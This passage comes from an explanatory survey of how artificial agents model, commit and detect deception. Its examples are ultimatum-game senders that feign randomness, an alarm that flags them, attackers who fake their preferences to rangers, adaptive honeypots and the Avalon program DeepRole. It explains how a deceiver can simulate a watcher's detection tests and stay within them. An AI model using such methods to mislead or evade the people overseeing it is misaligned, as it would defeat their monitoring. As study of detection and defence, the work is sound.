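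The low offers that follow do not make the receiver doubt that the sender is random, because a random sender is as likely to offer 0.1 eleven times in a row as to make any other particular series of eleven offers. In the first paper's simulations, the receiver's belief stayed wrong for all 12 rounds. On average, a deceptive sender with a threshold of 0.1 kept 40 per cent more than the receiver expected, and one with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70 per cent more.

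This sender pretends that nobody can influence it, whereas the sneaky seller pretends to be honest. As a result, the receiver stops refusing offers, which was the receiver's only means of bargaining.

A depth-2 receiver expects the trick and can deceive the sender in return. In the second paper, a receiver willing to accept any offer refused low ones as if it needed at least 0.35, which pushed the sender with the higher threshold to offer more. The sender still had an advantage, because it never had to offer more than 0.4.

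### Deciding whether to lie

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) applies similar reasoning to agents that deceive with statements. It defines deception as intending to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false, in order to achieve a further goal. The deceiver simulates what the target would conclude from each possible statement and looks for one that leads to the conclusion it wants. For example, a seller might claim that his laptops are in a nearby warehouse so that a buyer concludes that hers will arrive soon.

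The deceiver then estimates its chance of success:

P(success) = P(the target trusts me) × P(my model of the target is right)

The first factor also depends on how well the deceiver can judge the target's trust. If the seller estimates the two factors at 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.72. A reckless deceiver lies when the product is at least 0.25, so it would lie here, but a cautious one requires 0.75 and would stay honest. Similarly, a credulous target believes a statement if its trust in the speaker is at least 0.25, while a sceptical one requires 0.75.

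These thresholds are illustrative, and Sarkadi and colleagues do not model how agents would calculate trust or confidence. They also assume that a target who distrusts a speaker believes the opposite of what he says. A seller who knows that a buyer will reverse his statements can therefore deceive her by telling the truth. Their deceiver would not use this tactic, because it assumes in its simulation that the target will believe what it says.

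### Noticing deception without understanding it

Alon and colleagues accept that an agent cannot identify another that reasons more deeply than it does, but their method, the aleph-IPOMDP, lets it notice that something is wrong. The method adds an alarm and a defensive policy to the I-POMDP. After each round, the agent runs two tests on every type in its list.

The first test checks whether the opponent's actions are typical of that type. If the type would choose independently in each round, the agent compares how often each action a has occurred, F̂(a), with the probability that the type would choose it, F(a). The type passes if this holds for every action:

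|F̂(a) − F(a)| ≤ δ × F(a)

The constant δ sets how large a deviation the test allows. The test can be too strict in a short game. With 11 possible offers and 12 rounds, at least one offer must repeat, so even a random sender would always fail if δ were below about 0.83. Alon and colleagues therefore let δ vary with the round.

This version does not work for threshold senders, whose offers depend on what happened earlier. For the ultimatum game, the agent instead uses gzip, a file-compression program. The agent simulates many series of offers that the type might have made, compresses each one, and records its compression ratio. The type fails if the ratio for the real series falls outside the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ratios. A long run of identical offers, for instance, compresses more than a random-looking series would.

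In the second test, the agent simulates the total rewards it might have earned by now against that type. The type fails if the actual total does not lie between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals.

With Z₁ and Z₂ for the results of the two tests, and ∧ for "and", the agent updates each type's status like this:

fₜ = fₜ₋₁ ∧ Z₁ ∧ Z₂

A type that fails either test once is excluded for the rest of the game. When the agent has excluded every type, it raises the alarm and stops acting on its beliefs.

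The tests can detect what Bayes' rule missed because they evaluate each type on its own instead of comparing it with the others. A random sender is equally likely to make any particular series of eleven offers, but the probability that all eleven are 0.1 or less is about 1 in 140 million. Albrecht and Stone had this kind of test in mind when they suggested rejecting a model outright.

After an alarm in the ultimatum game, the receiver refuses every further offer, a policy called a grim trigger. Both players lose money as a result, and the sender can foresee this, so it has a reason to avoid setting off the alarm. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the agent instead plays minimax, choosing the action with the least bad worst case.

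### A fairer split of less money

With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the aleph-IPOMDP reduced the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent. The deceptive senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and keep the receiver's total reward within the expected range. Eventually they repeated themselves too often and set off the alarm.

A lower ratio does not mean that the receiver earned more. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of δ and ω. Against the deceptive sender with a threshold of 0.1, some combinations left the receiver's reward roughly unchanged and others cut it by more than half. The sender with a threshold of 0.5 took part only when δ and ω were low, because at other settings it would have had to make offers that were not worthwhile for it. No combination was best against every sender. Alon (2026) says in *Theory of Mind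 in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* that the method improves the protected agent's reward, but these results show that the improvement depends heavily on the settings.

High values of δ and ω also caused false alarms. The receiver then refused all further offers from a sender that really was random, and both lost money. The published algorithm suggests that this happened because the checks are strict and the sender has to pass one in every round. With ω at 0.3, the reward test accepts only the middle 40 per cent of simulated totals, so an honest random sender could fail a single check up to 60 per cent of the time. Unlike the thresholds in Wald's test, neither δ nor ω directly sets the rate of false alarms over a whole game.

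### Bluff and counter-bluff

In the zero-sum test, the players play one of two games, chosen at random, for 12 rounds. One player chooses a row and the other a column. The table shows what the row player gains and the column player loses.

| | Game 1, left | Game 1, middle | Game 1, right | Game 2, left | Game 2, middle | Game 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
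| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player may know which game it is, but the column player does not, and neither sees any payoffs until the end. A simple row player expects the column player to choose at random. In Game 1, that makes top worth 2 on average and bottom worth two thirds, so the row player plays top. A depth-0 column player can infer the game from this move and choose the column where it loses nothing, which is the middle in Game 1 and the left in Game 2.

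A depth-1 row player in Game 1 bluffs by opening with bottom. With the paper's settings, a simple player is about 600,000 times as likely to make this move when it knows it is in Game 2 as when it knows it is in Game 1. The column player believes the bluff and chooses left, which loses it 4 points a round. The gap between the players' rewards averaged 7 points, and the maximum in any round is 8.

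A depth-2 column player recognises the bluff and chooses right, winning 2 points whenever the row player plays bottom. The depth-1 row player cannot model such an opponent, so it attributes the unexpected choices to chance and keeps losing. With the aleph-IPOMDP, the row player notices that the choices are not typical of a depth-0 opponent and switches from bluffing to minimax, which in Game 1 means playing top. The column player's best reply is then the middle, and both score 0.

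The column player can also limit its losses without modelling its opponent. These payoffs have the features of Renault's example of partial revelation, in which the informed player's long-run value was 1 per round. The column player could use Blackwell's method, as the guard did against the intruder, to hold its average loss to about 1 in the long run, however deeply its opponent reasoned. Twelve rounds may be too few for this to work well.

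### Planning around the alarm

A deceiver who reasons more deeply than its victim can simulate the victim's alarm as well as the victim's beliefs. Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows how the alarm's tests work and can predict exactly when they will fail. They argue that the alarm is still useful because, to profit, the deceiver must at some point depart from the behaviour it is imitating. The tests limit how far and for how long it can depart.

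The sneaky seller needs to do this only once. His phone cases pass both tests, and the alarm goes off only after the laptop deal, when refusing to trade with him no longer hurts him. Alon and colleagues recognise the danger of a last-minute betrayal and say the method should account for it, but they do not include a defence.

They also discuss how to make false alarms less harmful. An agent could replace the pass-or-fail result with a degree of confidence, so that one odd action does not end the relationship. If the two sides can communicate, the agent could warn the other first. It might also respond to an alarm by reasoning more deeply, although this could start a computationally demanding arms race.

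### Too much suspicion

One risk of reasoning more deeply is over-mentalising, which means attributing more elaborate reasoning to others than they are doing. In an example from the paper on paranoia by Alon and colleagues, a friend does not return your wave because he has not seen you, but you might conclude that he is ignoring you, or even that he followed you there to upset you.

In the simulations, a depth-2 receiver took an average of five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for a depth-0 receiver. The deeper receiver took longer because it first had to rule out a deceiver pretending to be random.

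The depth-2 receiver lost more when it faced simple threshold senders. These senders open with offers close to zero, which a deceiver pretending to be random would avoid, so the receiver concluded that its opponent really was random and accepted most of its offers. Because these senders offer more only after a refusal, the receiver never discovered that it could have had a better deal. A depth-0 receiver would have kept refusing and done better.

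Alon and colleagues suggest that over-mentalising could help explain paranoia. The receiver's slow recognition of random senders fits this explanation, but the receiver lost more by being too compliant. Its list of possible sender types included random senders and depth-1 deceivers but no simple threshold senders. Adding every shallower type, as the aleph-IPOMDP paper proposes for future work, might prevent this error.

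When the researchers made the senders' choices much noisier, the depth-2 receiver attributed random offers to a benign depth-1 sender that often made mistakes, rather than suspecting a trick. The researchers conclude that noise leads to suspicion only if the observer thinks it is deliberate.

Some AI models also find meaning where there is none. *Mind the Motions* (2025) tested whether models could explain people's body language. The models gave meaningless gestures a psychological meaning far more often than they dismissed meaningful ones, even though most of the gestures were meaningful. Smaller models were also more likely to explain a meaningful gesture incorrectly. A model can over-interpret a gesture without interpreting it as hostile, so these errors are not evidence of paranoia. But a system that used such a model to detect hidden intentions might well flag innocent people.

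### Estimating how deeply others reason

If reasoning too shallowly or too deeply can hurt an agent's performance, the agent could try to estimate its opponent's depth. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this with cooperating language-model agents. In one game, two agents each chose A or B and scored points only if they chose differently. Pairs whose depths differed by one always scored the maximum of 75 points. Pairs whose depths were equal or differed by two scored nothing when the agents remembered only the previous round. In a navigation task, pairs whose depths differed by one finished in about 6 steps, while the other pairs averaged between 23 steps and the maximum of 30.

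The first result depends partly on there being only two options. Each extra layer of reasoning reverses an agent's choice, so an agent makes the same choice as a partner who reasons two layers less deeply. The result therefore does not show that a difference of one layer is best in general.

Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent models three hypothetical partners that reason at different depths, and counts how often each one's predicted action is wrong. In one version, the agent then responds to the prediction with the fewest past errors behind it. They found that the agent coordinated well with various partners.

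People can make similar estimates. Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, had participants play repeated games based on rock-paper-scissors against artificial opponents that reasoned at one of three depths. About 78 per cent of participants inferred the right depth, according to a model fitted to their choices, but their scores fell as the opponents reasoned more deeply. Like the I-POMDP, the model assumes that a person's own maximum depth limits the depth they can recognise in an opponent.

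The artificial opponents reasoned at one depth for 40 rounds at a time and did not try to hide it, and the partners in Mu and colleagues' study had good reason to be predictable. A deceiver could instead act like a shallow reasoner while little is at stake, and the adaptive agent would count each of those rounds as evidence that the deceiver reasons shallowly.

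## Modelling real attackers: poachers and network intruders

Unlike most of the deceivers described so far, which were programs with goals chosen by researchers, poachers and network intruders choose their own goals. The people trying to stop them have to work from evidence such as snares and log files.

### Patrols that a poacher can watch

Rangers can't be everywhere in a park, and a poacher who watches them for long enough will learn where they usually go. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg security game. The defender moves first by fixing the probability that she will protect each target. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching, then picks a target without knowing where the guards will be that day. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, mention scheduling systems at Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshal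 Service that rely on such games.

Suppose the guard is a team of rangers and the targets are a valley and a hillside in a park. A poacher gains 3 from a successful raid on the valley, 1 from a successful raid on the hillside, and nothing if the rangers are there. The rangers lose 1 whenever a raid succeeds. If they cover the valley with probability c and the hillside the rest of the time, the poacher can expect 3(1 − c) from the valley and c from the hillside. These are equal when c is 3/4. The rangers should cover the valley this often, or very slightly less so that the poacher definitely prefers the valley, because they will then stop about three quarters of his raids.

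The plan assumes that the poacher calculates exactly. In the quantal response model, he is more likely to choose a better target but sometimes chooses a worse one. The probability that he attacks target i is:

qᵢ = exp(Uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ)

Here U is the target's expected value to him, multiplied by a constant that represents how rational he is. When the constant is near zero he chooses at random, and when it is very large he always takes the best target. Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *CAPTURE*, describe a more accurate version called subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR, which replaces the expected value with a weighted sum:

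Uᵢ = w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty

The weights come from records of past attacks, so the model can represent a poacher who fears patrols more than his expected losses would justify.

For example, suppose the weights are −4 for coverage and 0.5 for reward, with no penalties. If the rangers cover the valley 75 per cent of the time, this poacher raids the hillside 73 per cent of the time, and they stop only 38 per cent of his raids instead of 75 per cent. Their best plan against him is to cover the valley about 56 per cent of the time, which stops about 52 per cent of his raids.

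### Snares that nobody finds

Estimating the weights requires knowing where poachers have attacked, but rangers know only where they have found signs of poaching. Rangers mostly follow certain trails, and snares are hard to see in dense forest.

Suppose poachers set snares in a forest in 50 per cent of seasons and in a nearby grassland in 20 per cent. If rangers find the snares 20 per cent of the time in the forest and 75 per cent of the time in the grassland, they will record poaching in 10 per cent of seasons in the forest and 15 per cent in the grassland. A model that treats these records as complete would wrongly rate the grassland as the higher risk and direct patrols there. The extra patrols would find more snares in the grassland, which would seem to confirm the model's rating.

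CAPTURE, the model that Nguyen and colleagues built for Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, estimates the chance of an attack separately from the chance of detecting one. With σ(x) standing for 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability, the two parts are:

P(attack) = σ(a × attacked last period + b × ranger coverage + landscape terms)

P(sign found | attack) = ranger coverage × σ(other landscape terms)

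The landscape terms are weighted sums of seven features, including animal density, slope and distance from roads. The model treats unpatrolled cells as missing data rather than as cells without poaching. It also assumes that a snare always means an attack, so only the absence of signs is ambiguous.

A worked case shows what the separation does. Suppose the rangers think there is a 40 per cent chance that poachers attacked a cell last season. If they searched it, would have found signs of an attack 20 per cent of the time and found nothing, the chance becomes:

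P(attack | nothing found) = 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6) = 0.35

Predicting the next season also requires an estimate of how often poachers return. In one of the fitted models, the weight a was 4.27, which means an attack in one period multiplied the odds of an attack in the next by about 70. The last column of the table uses this figure and assumes a 5 per cent chance of an attack if there was none last season.

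| What happened last season | Chance that poachers attacked then | Chance that they attack next season |
|---|---|---|
| Rangers found a snare | 100% | 79% |
| Nobody patrolled | 40% | 35% |
| Rangers found nothing, with a 20% chance of detection | 35% | 31% |
| Rangers found nothing, with a 90% chance of detection | 6% | 10% |

An empty-handed patrol in dense forest is thus hardly better evidence of safety than no patrol at all.

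Nguyen and colleagues fitted CAPTURE to records from 2003 to 2014, covering more than 2,500 cells of one square kilometre. Because the real attacks are hidden, they used expectation-maximisation, which guesses the missing facts and then refines the guess. They trained the model on four years of data at a time and tested it on the fifth. The AUC measures how well a model ranks cells with recorded poaching above cells without. For poaching of commercial animals such as buffalo, hippo and elephant, CAPTURE's average AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.58 for SUQR. Without its memory of past attacks, CAPTURE still reached 0.71, so most of the improvement came from other changes, such as allowing for missed snares.

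This test compares the predictions with what rangers found, not with what poachers did, so it misses the same attacks that the records miss. The records also can't fully separate the two parts of the model. If rangers find snares in a cell in 10 per cent of seasons, poachers may be attacking in half of all seasons and hiding their snares well, or attacking in a fifth and hiding them badly. The model's estimate therefore depends on its assumptions about landscape and how often poachers return. A marketplace has the same difficulty judging a seller when it doesn't know how many parcels the seller's carrier loses.

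Some of the fitted weights are hard to believe. In one category, the weight for ranger coverage was −1.78 in 2013 and −17.39 in 2014. Taken literally, these weights mean that going from no coverage to certain coverage would have divided the odds of an attack by 6 in 2013 and by about 36 million in 2014. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that patrols had more effect on poachers in 2014. The weights are all negative, which suggests deterrence, but such large swings probably mean the data were too sparse to measure it.

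### Testing the predictions in the field

CAPTURE was one step in the development of PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, which predicts where poachers will strike and plans patrols. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) note in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* that a later model, INTERCEPT, predicted better than CAPTURE although it did not account for imperfect detection. This is possible because a model can predict what rangers will find on their usual patrols without estimating how much they miss. It needs that estimate, however, if they are going to search somewhere new.

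Xu and colleagues handle missed snares by training 10 or 20 models on different parts of the data. Each model's training data includes every record of poaching, but leaves out cells where rangers found nothing and patrolled less than a minimum distance, which varies between models. A higher minimum leaves fewer false negatives but also less data, so the system weights each model's prediction by the model's performance on held-out data. This raised the AUC by 0.1 on average.

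*AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes the first field test, in which rangers visited two areas of Queen Elizabeth park that they had seldom patrolled but that the model rated as hotspots. A later test covered 27 areas over eight months. Xu and colleagues consider the two-area test inconclusive because it had no control group, and they note that only 9 per cent of the areas in the longer test were high-risk.

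They ran their own tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose areas with little history of patrols and rated each one as high, medium or low risk, but did not tell the rangers the ratings. The table combines both trials in Murchison Falls and shows only the first of the two in Srepok. The figures per 100 kilometres use the distances that Xu and colleagues report.

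| Park | Measure | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls | Cells where rangers found signs | 23 of 54 (43%) | 12 of 55 (22%) | 3 of 23 (13%) |
| Murchison Falls | Such cells per 100 km of patrol | 8.6 | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| Srepok | Cells where rangers found signs | 14 of 42 (33%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0 of 36 (0%) |
| Srepok | Such cells per 100 km of patrol | 13.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

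The differences between risk groups were statistically significant in both parks, but the Srepok result is more convincing. In Murchison Falls, rangers walked about 5 kilometres in each high-risk cell, twice as far as in the others. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the rangers' instincts agreed with the model, but a longer search also finds more snares. Per kilometre, medium-risk cells produced slightly more findings than high-risk ones. That measure is also flawed, because a cell counts only once however many snares it contains, so each extra kilometre of searching adds less. In Srepok, rangers patrolled by motorbike and covered 2.3 to 2.8 kilometres per cell in every risk group, and the predictions still held. In the second trial there, they found poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells and none in low-risk areas.

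Two other numbers from this work should be read with more caution. Rangers in Srepok removed over 1,000 snares in the first month of the test, when they would normally remove two or three hundred. But the researchers had deliberately sent them to equal numbers of high-, medium- and low-risk blocks, so the rangers were not following the model's advice. The park also had more than twice as many rangers as in 2016. Xu and colleagues themselves criticise the earliest test in Queen Elizabeth park for relying on comparisons with historical averages.

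They also report that their patrol planner increases the detection of snares by 30 per cent on average, but this figure comes from a calculation. The planner gives each cell a score:

score = predicted detections × (1 − β × uncertainty)

The constant β sets how strongly the planner avoids cells where the prediction is uncertain. Xu and colleagues used this score to compare plans that accounted for uncertainty with plans that ignored it. A plan chosen to maximise a score will always do at least as well on it as any other plan, so the comparison is weak evidence that accounting for uncertainty would help patrols find more real snares. The field tests support the risk predictions but did not test the routes or the game theory behind them.

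### Where the poaching models stand now

Xu and colleagues expected PAWS to become part of SMART, the program that more than 800 protected areas used to record patrols. SMART has since described a field test of PAWS in the Rio Bravo reserve in Belize. In October 2025, SMART formed an alliance with EarthRanger, a rival program for monitoring wildlife, according to WCS's *The SMART Partnership and EarthRanger Announce New Global Alliance to Transform Conservation* (2025). Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026) reports that the two are merging into a single product because some parks had been running both and moving data between them.

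Researchers have moved to more flexible models of poachers. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to learn patterns of attack that simpler models can't represent. It then looks for patrols that still work if the learned pattern is somewhat wrong, and tests them on synthetic and real poaching data. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) infers what poachers want from the targets they choose. It simulates poachers in a version of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon based on recorded elephant movements. The poachers see how often the rangers use each of 23 patrol schedules, then choose among 23 targets with some randomness. In one version, the rangers also change their patrols to learn the poachers' preferences faster.

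Models that learn from one park's records can miss poachers who go elsewhere. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reports that rhino killings in Hluhluwe-iMfolozi Park fell from 232 in 2024 to 97 in 2025, after officials began removing the animals' horns. In Kruger National Park, killings rose from 88 to 175. Officials think the poachers moved. If so, dehorning in Hluhluwe-iMfolozi raised the risk in Kruger without any change in Kruger's landscape or past attacks.

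### A poacher who lies about what he wants

The poachers in these models respond to patrols but do not try to influence what the rangers learn. Gan and colleagues consider an attacker who knows that the defender is testing different plans to learn the attacker's preferences.

In the example with the valley and the hillside, the poacher gains 3 from the valley but can behave as if he gained only 1. The rangers then conclude that he values both targets equally, and guard each one half the time. He raids the valley and gains 1.5 on average instead of 0.75, while the rangers stop only half of his raids instead of three quarters. Because he keeps behaving as a poacher with equal preferences would, the rangers can't detect the deception from his behaviour.

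The poacher in the example pretends that his gains are exactly the rangers' losses. Gan and colleagues prove that this kind of lie works much more generally. An attacker can always get the best result that lying allows by misleading the defender into choosing her maximin plan, the plan whose worst case is least bad. She could have computed this plan without learning anything about him, so she gains nothing by trying to learn.

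An attacker doesn't need much time to mislead a defender who is learning how he behaves. *Learning and Planning in the Feature Deception Problem* (2019) cites a result that a defender can learn a model similar to SUQR from an attacker's responses to only three different plans. He would have to fake his responses to those three before she settled on a plan, and then keep acting consistently with them.

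*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) shows that ignoring this kind of deception can leave a defender much worse off. In its example, one type of poacher gains by imitating another, and the rangers do better if they take this into account. Gan and colleagues first assumed a wide range of possible fake preferences, while other work had assumed a short list. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020), Birmpas, Gan and colleagues extend the analysis beyond security games and find that the attacker can always compute fake preferences that are optimal or nearly so.

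The proposed defence is for the rangers to decide in advance how they will respond to each set of preferences they might learn, choosing responses that leave a poacher worse off if he lies. If they seem to face a poacher with equal preferences, they could cover the valley 50 per cent of the time and the hillside only 49 per cent. A poacher who really had those preferences would now raid the hillside, so an impostor has to do the same to avoid being exposed. He gains 0.51, which is less than the 0.75 he would get by being honest. If the preferences are real, the rangers do only slightly worse, stopping 49 per cent of raids instead of 50.

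But the impostor could pretend to gain 1.1 from the valley instead of 1. Unless the rangers had prepared for this lie too, they would cover the valley 52 per cent of the time, and he would gain 1.43. The rangers therefore have to prepare for every type he might imitate. When the list of types is finite, Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for computing the best set of responses, under which the attacker does best to be honest. For longer or unknown lists, they suggest making his choice among equally good targets partly random, so that he can't rely on the one that suits him.

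They tested both methods in randomly generated games. Ignoring deception reduced the defender's payoff only slightly in most of these games, but much more when the attacker could pretend that the game was zero-sum. In those cases, the best responses recovered most of the loss, and sometimes nearly all of it. The analysis leaves out losses during the learning period and assumes that the attacker never drops his pretence, whereas the sneaky seller drops his when doing so is most profitable.

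Deceiving rangers is probably harder for poachers than the example suggests. A poacher who avoids the valley while the rangers are learning gives up animals, and if several poachers work independently, the others benefit without giving up any. An easier trick would be to leave a few old snares where nobody intends to hunt. CAPTURE treats every snare as evidence of an attack, and its fitted weights suggest that poachers usually return to the same place, so rangers who followed its predictions would go to the decoys.

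### Baits for a network intruder

Defenders can also use decoys such as honeypots, which usually just record what an intruder does. The intruder may leave before revealing a purpose. Shinde and colleagues built a honeypot that changes during the intrusion to get the intruder to reveal their goal. The defender uses a level-1 I-POMDP, so it models the intruder's beliefs but assumes that the intruder is not modelling it.

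She considers three types of attacker. A thief wants private data, such as employees' records. A saboteur wants to alter data that a business depends on, such as its databases. The third type, a persistent threat, wants permanent access to the computer with full administrative rights. The model describes the computer and the attack with 11 variables, such as which decoys are present and what rights the intruder has. Together, these variables allow 4,608 states.

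All three types of intruder begin by exploring the system, and the defender has trouble telling their searches apart in the logs, but she can clearly see when an intruder touches a decoy. She first gives him false information about his access rights, which makes him more likely to search for files or security flaws. When his next moves suggest a type, she sets out a decoy that should attract that type and watches whether he touches it.

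Putting out every decoy at once works badly. The intruder assumes that a computer holds only one kind of valuable data, so if he finds both private records and critical databases, he suspects a trap and leaves. The table shows how long intruders stayed across 30 simulated trials, with each intruder's type chosen at random.

| Defence | Average number of steps | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 4.30 | 7 |
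| All decoys from the start | 3.26 | 5 |
| Decoys chosen during the attack | 5.90 | 9 |

The longer visits helped the defender identify the attacker. Shinde and colleagues measured her error by cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability she gives to his true type. It is 1.10 when she considers all three types equally likely and zero when she is certain of the right one. With decoys chosen during the attack, her error fell sharply over the first three steps and often reached zero by the sixth. Both simpler defences ended with larger errors.

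They also tried the method on a real honeypot, where a program ran real exploits against a deliberately vulnerable version of Linux. The defender used a log-analysis tool to estimate what the intruder was doing. The logs were harder to interpret than the simulated observations, so her error came close to zero but didn't reach it. She still kept the intruder engaged longer and identified him better than the simpler defences did.

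In both tests, however, the attackers were programs that followed the best policies for the three types in the defender's model. The tests therefore show that she can tell these types apart when her list of types is complete, but not how well she would do against people, who might have other goals or explore out of curiosity. Human intruders may also know about honeypots. When the defender thought the attacker saw even a 10 per cent chance of decoys, the simulated attacker often left quickly.

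When an intruder leaves early, the defender may not learn his goal, but she may still have protected her network. If intruders suspect that any computer might be a honeypot, some may abandon real ones too. A more patient intruder could stay and take bait that does not interest him, just as the poacher pretends not to prefer the valley. A level-1 defender would probably believe him, because she does not model intruders as trying to influence her beliefs.

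### What each defender can see

Rangers and honeypot operators both work from partial observations, but they are missing different things.

| | Rangers in a park | Defender of a honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of hostility | A snare shows that someone poached | Entering the honeypot is suspicious in itself |
| What escapes notice | Attacks in unsearched places and well-hidden snares | The purpose of ambiguous actions, and every attacker who goes elsewhere |
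| Linking actions to one attacker | Usually impossible from a snare alone | Easy within a single visit |
| Time between observations | Weeks or months | One action |
| What the defender can change | Where and how long to search | What the intruder finds and believes |

These differences affect which methods are useful. Rangers can treat all poachers as a group and estimate where attacks are likely, without learning who set each snare. Their main problem is deciding what it means when a search finds nothing. The honeypot's defender follows one intruder at a time, so she can revise her belief about his type after every move and choose the next bait to test that belief. She sees far more of him than rangers see of a poacher, but she learns nothing about intruders who never enter the honeypot.

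For both defenders, the first useful evidence is already a hostile act or an unexplained visit, so neither has to judge whether somebody with a clean record will turn hostile later. An employee who plans to steal from a database he uses every day may leave no such evidence before the theft, because he has no reason to enter the honeypot and his queries can look exactly like his work.

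## Learning to find hidden opponents in games and cooperative teams

Rangers never learn how many snares they missed, so nobody can fully check a model of poachers. Hidden-role games such as Werewolf, in which some players secretly belong to an opposing side, avoid this problem because researchers assign the roles and know who is hostile. They can score detection by the probability that observers give to each player's true role, and deception by how much a hostile player lowers that probability. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026), for example, language-model agents play Werewolf without access to the true roles, which the researchers use only for evaluation after the game.

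These games are easier for the observer than a marketplace in one respect, because the players usually know how many opponents they have and what those opponents want. The observer's list of possible types therefore usually includes the right one.

### Deducing who the spies are

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) introduces DeepRole, a program that plays five-player Avalon. Three players are loyal and two are spies, one of whom is the Assassin. The spies and one loyal player, Merlin, know who the spies are.

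In each round, players take turns proposing a team of two or three for a mission until a majority approves one. The team members then secretly support or sabotage the mission. Loyal players have to support it, but spies can do either, and one sabotage makes it fail. Everyone learns how many team members sabotaged the mission but not which ones. The spies win if three missions fail. If three succeed, the loyal players win unless the Assassin can then identify Merlin.

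A spy who supports a mission builds trust, as the sneaky seller does with phone cases. But spies can't support every mission, because after three successful missions they can win only if the Assassin guesses correctly.

Suppose Cara is loyal and is playing with Ann, Ben, Dan and Eve, two of whom are spies. There are six possible pairs of spies, so each of the four is a spy with probability 50 per cent. Ann and Ben go on the first mission, and there is exactly one act of sabotage, so the spies can't be Dan and Eve. If each spy independently sabotages a mission with probability 50 per cent, this result is equally likely under the other five pairs, because one spy or two spies on the mission would produce exactly one act of sabotage half the time. Each remaining pair now has a probability of 20 per cent. Ann belongs to three of them and Dan to two, so Ann is a spy with probability 60 per cent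 and Dan with probability 40 per cent.

A second mission, with Ann, Cara and Dan, then succeeds. The probability of success is one if neither Ann nor Dan is a spy, one half if one of them is, and one quarter if both are.

| Cara's probability that each player is a spy | Ann | Ben | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After the failed mission | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
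| After the successful mission | 45% | 73% | 27% | 55% |

The second update depends on the assumed rate of sabotage. If spies always supported the second mission to gain trust, Cara would learn nothing from its success.

DeepRole makes similar calculations, but it considers 60 assignments of roles instead of pairs of spies. There are ten possible pairs, and for each pair, three players who could be Merlin and two who could be the Assassin. After each event, it updates its belief in an assignment ρ like this:

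new belief in ρ ∝ old belief in ρ × [1 if ρ is possible, 0 if not] × Πᵢ P(player i's actions | ρ)

The middle term is necessary because the program calculates each player's probabilities separately. If Ann and Ben were both loyal, each would certainly have supported the first mission, so the product of their probabilities for that assignment is 1, even though the mission failed. Without the middle term, Cara would give the impossible pair of Dan and Eve twice the weight of any other pair. This would raise the pair's probability from 17 to 29 per cent, and she would trust Ann and Ben more because their mission had failed.

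### Choosing moves by regret

DeepRole chooses its actions using counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that earlier programs had used for poker. It simulates the game against itself many times. At each decision, it calculates each option's regret, which is how much better that option would have done than the current strategy, with more weight given to situations that the other players' choices make likely. It then adds up each option's regrets, replaces negative totals with zero, and chooses each option with a probability proportional to its total. If sabotage has a total regret of 3 and support has 1, a spy sabotages the mission 75 per cent of the time.

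This procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games but may not with more players, so Serrino and colleagues had to test whether it produced good strategies for Avalon.

Avalon is also too large to simulate in full. A game can have up to 25 proposals, each with 10 possible teams and 16 ways for the vote to go, which gives 160²⁵, or about 10⁵⁵, possible public histories. DeepRole therefore looks ahead only a short way, then uses one of 45 neural networks to estimate the loyal side's chance of winning under each assignment of roles, given the current belief. The researchers trained the networks from the end of the game backwards, without human games.

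### Playing with and against people

DeepRole generally did better than five other programs, including one that followed hand-written logical rules. Serrino and colleagues also let it play on a website for Avalon enthusiasts. The table shows how often a fifth player won after joining four others who were all of one kind.

| Role of the fifth player | DeepRole joins four DeepRoles | Human joins four DeepRoles | DeepRole joins four humans | Human joins four humans |
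|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 46.9% | 38.8% | 60.0% | 48.1% |
| Loyal | 34.4% | 25.6% | 51.4% | 40.3% |
| Spy | 65.6% | 57.8% | 67.4% | 59.7% |

The difference in the groups of four DeepRoles is too large to be chance, since humans joined such groups 1,451 times. But all four DeepRoles ignored everything the human typed in the chat, which took away one of the human's main tools.

The evidence from games with four humans is weaker, because DeepRole played only 80 such games. It also happened to be a spy in 54 per cent of them, compared with 40 per cent for humans, and spies win more often. Given its win rates in each role, it would have won about 57.8 per cent of games instead of 60 if it had been a spy 40 per cent of the time. The adjusted rate is about 1.7 standard errors above the human rate, which is promising but not conclusive.

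The probability DeepRole assigned to the true pair of spies rose quickly in games where three missions succeeded. In games where three missions failed, it often had not identified the spies.

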